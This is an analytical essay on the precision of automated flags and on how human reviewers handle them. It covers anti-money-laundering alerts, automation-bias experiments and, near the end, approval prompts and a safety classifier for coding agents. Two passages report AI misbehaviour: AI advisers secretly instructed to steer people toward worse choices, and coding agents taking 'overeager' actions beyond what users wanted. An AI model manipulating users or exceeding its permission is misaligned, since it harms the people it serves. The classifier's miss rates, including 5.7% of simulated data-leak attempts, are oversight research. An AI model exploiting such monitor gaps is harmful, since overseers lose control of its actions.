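The survey does not establish that 96% of alerts are false, or that only one in 625 is useful (4% of 4%), though people often read it that way.

Closing an alert does not establish that the customer was innocent. Because analysts close so many alerts, even a low error rate among them would matter. Suppose that each of the 640,000 reports came from a single alert and that half the reports described real crimes. The survey's figures are consistent with either 1% or 5% of the 15.36 million closed alerts also involving real crimes. At 1%, the precision of the alerts would be about 3%, and analysts would have dismissed about a third of the crimes that the software had flagged. At 5%, precision would be about 7%, and analysts would have dismissed about 71% of the flagged crimes.

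A report that the police never follow up isn't necessarily wrong either, since it may describe a real crime that nobody had time to investigate. The 4% also includes only inquiries that the bank received and recorded, but investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, searched it in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025.

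FinCEN's own figures can mislead in the opposite direction. About 71% of the cases that IRS investigators opened had a suspicious-activity report linked to the main suspect. This figure is closer to a sensitivity than a precision, because it measures the share of suspects who had been reported, not the share of reported people who were criminals. Only about 10% of the investigations began with such a report, so the reports more often added to an investigation that had started some other way.

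According to FBI figures, suspects in five of its investigation programmes appeared in about 20,000 suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2025, or 0.4% of the year's total. But other agencies also use the reports, and some reports will matter only years later. The true precision could therefore be far higher than 0.4%, and these counts aren't enough to calculate it.

### How analysts handle the alerts

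If only 4% of alerts deserve a report, a careful analyst would close the other 96%, so a high closure rate doesn't by itself show alert fatigue. The time spent on each alert is a better indicator. Compliance Services Group, a consultancy, describes a bank penalised by FinCEN where analysts reviewed an average of 100 alerts a day, or less than five minutes per alert in an eight-hour day.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) reports that TD Bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018 and that its analysts handled fewer than 60% of alerts within the bank's time limits. When a senior executive raised concerns the next year, the head of the anti-money-laundering programme replied in part that the bank could "identify opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor". Contractors helped clear the backlog, but employees complained that the contractors'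 work was "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent".

Understaffing explains these problems at least as well as false alerts do. To show that false alerts themselves make analysts careless, a researcher would have to vary the share of false alerts and measure how many real cases the analysts miss.

The nearest controlled studies involve payment fraud, not money laundering. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to judge online purchases. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also a model's fraud score, and finally also an explanation of which details had influenced the score. The explanations appeared to make them more accurate. But the researchers had selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent, and the analysts always saw the explanations last, after practising without them.

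In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. The retailer's software approved the 82% of purchases with the lowest scores and rejected the 3% with the highest, and analysts reviewed most of the rest. In the new study, 15% of purchases were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real work. The analysts could also pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. The researchers included some random or irrelevant explanations as controls.

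The researchers measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions rather than accuracy. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs the retailer the goods and a surcharge, while rejecting an honest one may lose the sale and perhaps the customer. This applies the cost rule from the first section, weighting each decision by the purchase price. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) reports that, by this measure, none of the three explanation methods did better than showing the score alone, and the methods did not differ significantly from each other.

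The base rate may have contributed to the different results. If the details of a purchase triple the odds of fraud, the probability of fraud is 35% where 15% of purchases are fraudulent and 75% where half are. An analyst used to the first setting would be too lenient in the second, and anything that made them more suspicious would improve their accuracy. However, the second study also changed the measure of success and the choices open to the analysts, so we can't tell which change mattered. With only three analysts, neither study supports broad conclusions about the profession.

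Dutch benefits staff had to search whole files because they could not see why the software had selected a parent. The second fraud study suggests that showing them the reasons would not alone have improved their decisions. An explanation shows the reviewer where to look but adds no independent evidence.

Fraud analysts also get feedback that anti-money-laundering analysts lack. When they approve a fraudulent card payment, the card's owner usually complains, so their employer can find out how often they were wrong. Employers don't learn about missed money laundering this way, because the launderer has no reason to complain.

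### Testing on either side of the threshold

Banks can check whether an alert threshold is set correctly by sampling cases close to it, a method called above-the-line and below-the-line testing. According to Sphinx's *AML Model Validation Requirements*, testers first rerun old transactions with a lower threshold and review a sample of the extra alerts. They then raise the threshold and sample the alerts that would disappear.

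Suppose a rule flags customers who send more than $20,000 abroad in a week. Lowering the limit to $15,000 would have produced 400 more alerts last quarter, and investigators review a sample of 100. If 2 of the 100 justify a report, the lower limit would have yielded about 8 more reports for 400 more reviews. If 30 do, the current limit missed about 120 reportable cases. The bank would also sample alerts for transfers totalling between $20,000 and $25,000, and if almost none justified a report, it could raise the limit.

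This measures the quality of the alerts that a change would add or remove, but it relies on investigators' judgement of what is suspicious, not proof of a crime. It also finds only activity that nearly met an existing rule, so a bank needs random audits of unflagged cases to find other kinds of laundering.

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) reports that U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts its system could produce, and that one employee noted the number depended "solely on staffing levels". As late as 2012, the bank had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. From 2007, it also ran tests on transactions that fell below its alert thresholds. In November 2011, staff concluded that half of the below-threshold transactions they had reviewed over the past year had led to a suspicious-activity report.

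That is about 12 times the rate of reports per alert in the 2017 survey. Even allowing for differences between banks, the threshold was clearly too high, because a review with an even chance of finding something reportable is worth an investigator's time. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the tests in April 2012. When it later re-examined part of the period, it filed more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million.

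American rules on such tests may be loosening. The consultancy Stout's *Modernizing AML Transaction Monitoring Model Risk Management* notes that new supervisory guidance, SR 26-2, narrows the definition of a "model". Simple rule-based thresholds may no longer count as models, so they might not need full validation. But simple thresholds can still be unsafe, as U.S. Bank's were, and those were also part of a rule-based system.

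### Takáts's model of crying wolf

U.S. Bank investigated too little, but the economist Előd Takáts worried about banks reporting too much. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), he argues that when the government punishes banks heavily for missed reports but not for false ones, they will report almost anything. Investigators then learn less from each report about whom to pursue.

The model is a game between one bank and the government over a single transaction. It makes these assumptions:

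- The bank can pay to monitor the transaction. If it does, it gets a high or low signal of money laundering, which is informative but sometimes wrong.
- Filing a report costs the bank a little. The report can't convey how strong the bank's suspicion was, so the government sees only whether there is one.
- The government decides how hard to investigate, with or without a report. More effort makes it more likely to learn the truth but costs more.
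- If the government proves money laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines the bank for reporting an honest customer.

A bank with a low signal compares the cost of a report with the fine it might face for staying silent. Write c for the cost of a report, q for the probability of laundering given a low signal, I for the probability that the government uncovers the truth without a report, and F for the fine. The bank reports even a transaction that looks innocent when

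q × I × F > c.

Suppose 1% of transactions involve laundering and a bank's monitoring signal is right 90% of the time for both laundering and legitimate transactions. After a low signal, which suggests no laundering, the probability of laundering is about 0.11%. If the government uncovers 1% of unreported laundering and a report costs $50, the bank will report every transaction once the fine for not reporting laundering exceeds about $4.5 million. If monitoring also costs $5 per transaction, a fine below about $116,000 is too low to make the bank monitor at all.

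Between those two limits, the bank reports only high signals. A report then raises the probability of laundering from 1% to about 8%, a likelihood ratio of 9. Above the upper limit, the bank reports every transaction, so a report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability at 1%. The government then prosecutes no more laundering than it would without any monitoring, but the monitoring and reports still cost money.

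Takáts therefore recommends lower fines, or a fee for each report so that false ones also cost the bank money. His argument implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more and banks will be more likely to face a fine for what they failed to report. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined the cruder approach of doubling the minimum amounts in the rules to reduce filings. FinCEN estimated that this would have cut banks' suspicious-activity reports by 21% in 2018. But it would have removed reports involving small sums, however strong the suspicion.

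The historical evidence for the model is suggestive but fairly weak. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual increase in reports from banks and similar institutions more than doubled, from about 20,000 in 1997–2000 to about 45,000 in 2001–2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. This is consistent with the model, as Takáts says, but prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, and there was no comparison group of banks that faced lower fines.

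Baer (2017) described the same incentive in *Greg Baer Testimony*, telling Congress on behalf of the banking industry that compliance officers file "defensive" reports to protect themselves. The industry has an interest in making this argument, but FinCEN, which had no such interest, complained in 2005 that banks seemed to be filing reports to avoid trouble, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

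Better-controlled evidence from Italy counts against the idea that pressure on banks always produces useless reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data from the Italian authorities to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This doesn't refute Takáts's model, because in that model more pressure helps when banks are doing too little, and an inspection can also teach a bank what to look for.

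### Fewer alerts at TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, kept its costs down by leaving most transactions out of its monitoring software. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the software did not screen 92% of the bank's transactions, which were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. The gaps included nearly all domestic electronic transfers between banks and most cheques. No one could have learned anything about these transactions from the precision of the alerts that the bank did produce.

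Some of the existing rules could hardly ever raise an alert. In 2020 the bank extended two rules designed for wire transfers to cover Zelle, an app for sending money to other people. The rules flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but the bank allowed each customer to move only $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days. Even so, it told its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle.

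The bank had a policy of keeping budgets flat from year to year, and managers judged possible changes by how many alerts they would add. They dropped a plan to include Zelle in some rules on terrorist financing because it would have produced too many alerts. When staff proposed updating the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". They were assuming that the unwanted alerts were false, since nobody had investigated them. By late 2021, staff had been told that a new rule was "regrettable spend" unless it was absolutely required.

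TD Bank knew about the U.S. Bank case. After U.S. Bank settled in 2018, a senior TD manager assured an internal committee that TD tested below the threshold of every scenario. In fact, TD had effectively stopped this testing by the beginning of 2018, and between 2018 and 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of about 40 scenarios.

Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One of them, led by a man employees knew as David, sometimes deposited over a million dollars in cash in a single day. Branch staff found this suspicious without the help of software, and one manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Internal reports repeatedly identified companies in David's network as extreme outliers. The only recipient of these reports, an executive, later said that she had not read them carefully because she thought other executives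 were getting them too.

In October 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case, and FinCEN imposed a separate penalty of $1.3 billion. In 2013, regulators had fined the bank only $37.5 million for failing to report a fraud scheme. In Takáts's model, a bank that expects small fines saves money by not monitoring, and TD's behaviour after 2013 fits the model. The 2024 penalties give other banks a strong reason to monitor more, but could also encourage defensive reporting. Suspicious-activity reports rose 8% in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars, but they had been rising for years before the penalties.

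## Experiments on how people use a machine's verdict

Banks rarely find out which of the alerts they closed were real, so researchers can't use bank records to measure how well analysts judge alerts. They instead study cases where they know the machine was wrong, either because they planned the errors or because someone later found a fault. They can then compare how often people follow wrong verdicts and right ones.

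### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score at its child-welfare hotline. Call workers listen to allegations of abuse or neglect and decide which ones to "screen in", meaning a social worker is sent to the family. Software uses the county's records to estimate how likely it is that a child will have to leave home, or that someone will call about the child again, and displays this as a score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for leaving home is 18 or more, the call gets a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

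The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros for families who did have a history, so the software had shown wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied 11,802 calls on which workers had been free to decide. They compared each score shown with the score the model would have given with accurate records.

Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others, so they were not simply following the screen. The visits suggest that they were right, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the visited families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

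The workers did take the software into account. They screened in about 45% of calls overall both before and after its introduction, but among calls whose correct score warranted a mandatory flag, the share rose from 58% to 71%.

The workers found it harder to resist a wrong flag than a wrong score. They screened in 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag and 57% of those where the flag was a mistake, which suggests that they caught some of the mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a reanalysis by the same researchers, compared the wrongly flagged calls with similar calls that had no flag. The odds of a screen-in were about 2.4 times as high for the wrongly flagged calls, and the visits that followed were less likely to lead to help for the family. Only 41 calls were wrongly flagged, too few for a firm conclusion. The two results are compatible,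 because workers can recognise some wrong flags and still follow too many of them.

The fault did not affect calls at random, so the families whose scores were too low may have differed from the others in ways that workers could hear on the phone. This makes it hard to measure how much the wrong scores influenced the workers, but the finding that they used other evidence still holds. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's correct history directly in the county's records. Many had also learned the job before the software existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who joined later would do as well. Michigan's fraud staff, by contrast, often had only an average wage that the software had calculated.

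### Radiologists and double counting

The call workers had evidence that the software lacked, but a radiologist who uses AI usually looks at the same image as the AI, which makes it harder to combine the two opinions correctly.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, reports an experiment with more than 225 radiologists and an AI tool for chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that seeing the AI's assessment did not change the radiologists' average accuracy. Their estimates did move towards the AI's. Seeing its assessment made them more accurate when the AI was confident, especially when it was confident that a patient was healthy, and less accurate when it was uncertain.

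The researchers compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. With two sources of evidence, the rule in odds form is:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR(own evidence) × LR(machine's output, given own evidence)

LR stands for likelihood ratio. The last factor is how many times more often the machine produces this output in guilty cases than in innocent ones, among cases that look the same to the reviewer. If the machine and the reviewer rely on unrelated clues, this factor equals the machine's ordinary likelihood ratio. If the machine has only picked up what the reviewer already saw, the factor is 1, and the output should not change the reviewer's judgement.

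The radiologists departed from this rule by giving the AI's assessment too little weight, which the researchers call AI neglect. They also treated that assessment as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose that 5% of patients have a disease and that a faint shadow on an X-ray raises the probability to 30%. The odds rise from 1:19 to 3:7, a likelihood ratio of about 8. A radiologist notices the shadow and estimates 30%. The AI also displays 30%, based on the same shadow, so the radiologist's estimate should stay at 30%. A radiologist who takes the display for a separate finding double counts the shadow, multiplying the odds by 8 again and ending up at 78%.

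With AI neglect, a radiologist who treats the AI's assessment as independent but gives it too little weight can over-use it in one case and under-use it in another. Suppose the radiologist gives it half its proper weight, by multiplying the odds by the square root of 8. The result is about 55%, which is too high if the AI detected only the shadow. If the AI had found separate evidence of the same strength, 55% would be too low, because the right answer would be 78%.

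Double counting may also explain why uncertain assessments did harm and confident ones did not. If the radiologist and the AI both put the probability at 0.5%, double counting lowers it to about 0.05%, and the patient goes home either way. It matters most for cases in the middle, where it can push the estimate across the treatment threshold. The Dutch officials who could not see that the risk score already included nationality could have made the same mistake.

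In another experiment, Moehring's team gave fact-checkers an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI alone, and they sometimes overruled it even when it was 95% confident. This was mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge. The radiologists, by contrast, judged their own readings fairly accurately but undervalued the AI's.

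### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Radiologists can also follow AI too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI system but in fact chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

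| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

This is automation bias, which means following a machine's output despite available evidence against it. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the machine's suggestion was wrong.

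A reader who copied every suggestion would have rated 70% of the last 40 mammograms correctly. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced readers would have scored about 62% and the very experienced ones about 71%. The inexperienced readers must therefore have rejected some correct suggestions.

Following a wrong suggestion can be reasonable. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the readers some grounds for trusting the rest. Even someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly will follow some wrong advice from a source that is usually right. Agarwal and colleagues compared their radiologists' judgments with the Bayesian answer, so they could show that the radiologists undervalued the AI. Dratsch and colleagues compared responses to right and wrong suggestions, which shows how strongly the suggestions influenced the readers but not how much influence was justified.

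### Alarms that are often false

Flags that are mostly wrong raise the opposite concern, that people will stop responding. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, had students work on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered nearly all or nearly none.

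These students had not neglected how often the alarms were right. But matching their response rate to that frequency is a poor strategy when true and false alarms look alike. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and someone answers 25 of the 100 at random. They will answer about 6 true alarms and miss the other 19. By the rule from the first section, they should answer every alarm if a miss is more than three times as bad as a needless response, and none otherwise.

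Bank analysts who escalate 4% of their alerts could have the same problem if they have learned that about 4% is normal and choose which alerts to escalate almost at random.

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) examined whether false alarms do more damage than misses. The researchers distinguish compliance, acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, getting on with other work while it is silent. They had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an imperfect alarm. An alarm that missed problems seemed to affect only reliance, but one that raised false alarms affected both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more. That ranking depends on the stakes in the laboratory task, and missing a money launderer may be far more serious than missing a signal there.

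Field evidence partly contradicts the cry-wolf effect, the idea that false alarms make people ignore true ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues analysed 495 alerts that warned American controllers of aircraft getting too close to each other. Of these, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true alerts more often or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Like the hotline workers, they had their own view of the situation and could recognise many of the false alerts.

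Some of the best evidence of alert fatigue in ordinary work comes from medicine. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to automatic reminders in patients' records. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same appointment, and it also fell as more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The study was observational, so clinicians may have accepted fewer reminders because the patients who triggered many of them had more urgent problems. Still, the results suggest that an office reviewing misbehaviour flags should first remove repeated flags about matters that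 a reviewer has already settled.

### Advice with no right answer

People who hand work to an AI agent usually assume that they still make the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin. Fifty professional analysts used a Claude agent to help them evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

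*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an experiment in which analysts had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure a farm's output per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. A coin flip secretly determined which option an AI agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if they had chosen independently.

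KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent gave its view first in 77% of the decisions, so many of the analysts probably had no opinion yet to abandon. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. The agent's stance on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Its influence on the earlier decisions mattered more, because the four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations.

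The 86% does not estimate how often a reviewer would confirm a wrong flag. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and there was no base rate or precision for the analysts to neglect. The agent also did much of the work and argued for its choice in conversation, whereas a flag may be only a word on a screen. The analysts had less reason to resist than a reviewer who might punish an innocent person, because choosing between measures of farm output accuses nobody.

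When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A manager who reads a reviewer's well-argued reasons for confirming a flag therefore can't tell whether the reviewer found them independently. Agreement between two reviewers may not be much stronger evidence if both use the same AI model. Without any instructions, the agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs, so both reviewers would probably get the same arguments.

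IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed how much the analysts deferred. But expertise does seem to help when an answer can be wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less.

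In an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an option the researchers had designed to be worse. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), these advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly 5 to 8, and more than three-quarters of the people they advised still called them helpful. A reviewer's satisfaction with a tool is therefore poor evidence that it improves their decisions.

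### What changes reviewers' behaviour

One possible remedy for anchoring is to have people judge the case before they see the machine's verdict. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, where 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most.

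The method also works in a task much closer to flag review. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether defendants were guilty. Wrong advice from an AI harmed their judgements more when they saw it before deciding for themselves than when they saw it afterwards.

However, judging first can also make people reject good advice. When 19 veterinary radiologists recorded their own findings before seeing an AI's, they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022, *Who Goes First?*). Judging first makes reviewers more independent of the machine but gives them no new evidence. Suppose the anchored reviewer from the first section judged first and then confirmed 85% of true flags and 60% of false ones, instead of 95% and 70%. The precision of the confirmed flags would rise only from 55%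 to 56%.

Some direct evidence supports showing numbers as counts. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), Cao, Liu and Huang showed people an AI's verdicts on possible skin cancers and its certainty about each image. Showing accurate certainty levels was not enough by itself, but people adjusted their reliance better when the researchers expressed those levels as frequencies. An office would more often show reviewers how many past flags of the same kind were correct. The result is encouraging for that approach but doesn't settle whether it would work.

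Showing people the machine's reasons has had mixed results, including in the fraud-analyst studies at the online retailer. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had 731 participants solve mazes with an AI's help across five studies. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. This suggests that pointing a reviewer to a particular payment or paragraph would help more than listing the factors behind a score.

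*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports larger gains. Microsoft gave security analysts an AI agent that sorts emails reported by staff as possible phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or other information). Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as a control group, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. Both the agent's explanations and its ordering of the queue made them more efficient. Putting the most likely attacks first raises the base rate among the emails that analysts read first, which makes their task easier even if they reason no better. Microsoft was testing its own product, so a trial by an outside group would be useful.

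Accountability can also help, depending on what people have to answer for. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that participants who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors from relying on an automated aid. A measure that rewards only cuts in housing benefit, like the one for British councils, could instead push staff towards agreeing with the flag.

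### Is over-reliance a form of base-rate neglect?

Mikhaylova and colleagues propose that people over-rely on AI because they neglect the base rate. The experiments suggest this is at most part of the explanation. A reviewer who neglects the base rate leaves out the prior odds in Bayes' rule, while one with automation bias leaves out their own evidence about the case.

Suppose a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, the base rate is 1%, and the reviewer finds an innocent explanation that is ten times as common among innocent cases as among guilty ones. The table shows what the reviewer would conclude by leaving out different parts of the calculation.

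| What the reviewer leaves out | Estimated probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% |
| The innocent explanation | 48% |
| The base rate | 90% |
| Both | 99% |

Someone who makes both errors needs to correct both. Learning the base rate alone would lower their estimate from 99% to 48%, and considering the innocent explanation without learning the base rate would lower it only to 90%.

The mammography readers in Dratsch's study seem to have made mainly the second kind of error, because the image contradicted the suggestion. Researchers also count it as automation bias when a pilot overlooks a problem that the automatic systems failed to flag, and base-rate neglect can't explain that either. The first section's test, which gives reviewers the same flagged file at different base rates, would help separate the two errors. If reviewers behave as though guilt and innocence were equally likely,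 their over-reliance should be worst when misbehaviour is rare and disappear when half the cases are guilty. Any over-reliance that remained at a 50% base rate would need another explanation.

Many systems ask users how confident they are in a decision. Mikhaylova and colleagues make the useful suggestion of asking for the probability of the outcome instead, because in earlier experiments people were less confident when the AI was less certain, but no less likely to follow it. Their prototype asks for this estimate before showing the AI's suggestion and error rates. It then calculates the probability with Bayes' rule and lets the user move a slider to see how much the starting estimate affects the result. Nobody has yet tested whether the prototype improves decisions, and it would have been little help to Dutch officials who started from an invented figure of 80%.

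### When reviewers rubber-stamp and when they dismiss

People are most likely to accept a machine's verdict without question when they see it before forming a view and have nothing else to check it against. This probably becomes more likely after a run of correct verdicts, as in the mammography experiment, and when disagreeing is harder than agreeing. The hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a call with a mandatory flag, and they showed signs of automation bias on those calls. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review also links over-reliance to time pressure and complex tasks.

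People are more likely to dismiss a flag when they have learned that most flags are false and checking each one takes them away from other work. They are also more likely to do so when they get repeated flags about the same matter or see the software keep making the same mistake. Overconfidence can lead people to dismiss flags even when the machine is very accurate, as it did among the fact-checkers.

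Whether people follow a machine may also depend on whether it is judging a fact or predicting behaviour. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, while people more often reject a machine's predictions about what someone will do. Whether a student used AI or a claimant hid wages is a question of fact, so reviewers of such flags may be more inclined to follow the machine than people who use scores to predict behaviour. The radiologists, however, were making diagnoses and still gave the AI too little weight, so this is only a tendency.

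In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. If reviewers of flags are equally slow to adjust, they will keep confirming a detector's flags for some time after it gets worse, or keep dismissing them for some time after it improves.

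## Approval prompts for coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Before taking an action that could cause damage, such as deleting shared code or sending data over the internet, it may ask the user for approval. This prompt is a flag with a very low threshold. It appears because that type of action needs permission, even if nothing about this one looks suspicious, so nearly all prompts concern harmless actions.

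Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that company policy determines when Codex must ask to go outside it. The user can approve a single action or every action of that type for the rest of the session. These requests slow the work down. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person.

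### What the approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's prompts. In August the company put the figure at 97%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 approval prompts, 5 of them for harmful actions. A careful user refuses all 5, along with 25 harmless actions that they want done differently. A careless user approves all 5 harmful actions and refuses 30 harmless ones, perhaps because they have changed their mind about the task.

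| User | Harmless actions approved (of 995) | Harmful actions approved (of 5) | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 970 | 0 | 97% |
| Careless | 965 | 5 | 97% |

With harm this rare, the overall rate is

approval rate = 0.995 × (rate for harmless actions) + 0.005 × (rate for harmful actions).

If 0.5% of actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer who refuses only those will approve 99.5% of all actions, which is more than Claude Code's users approve. A careless reviewer who approves everything will have an overall approval rate only half a percentage point higher. Only their approval rates for harmful actions, 0% and 100%, clearly distinguish the two.

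Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission prompts. Unsatisfactory plans are presumably far more common than dangerous commands, so this difference doesn't show that users read plans more carefully.

Users' settings are better evidence that they are tired of prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had not made clear what the command would do to the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is, but they show that some users never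 had a real chance to judge the action.

### Replacing most prompts with a classifier

Anthropic's auto mode uses an AI classifier, instead of the user, to decide whether to allow the agent's actions. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. The agent can read files and edit files within the project without approval. For most other actions, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might influence its decision.

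Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Both stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions but missed 17% of the overeager ones. Because 17% of 52 is 9 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, the full classifier missed 5.7%.

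If these error rates held for the 1,000 actions in the example, the results would be as follows.

| Classifier | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions blocked | Precision of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 85 | 4.7 | 5% |
| Both stages | 4 | 4.2 | 51% |

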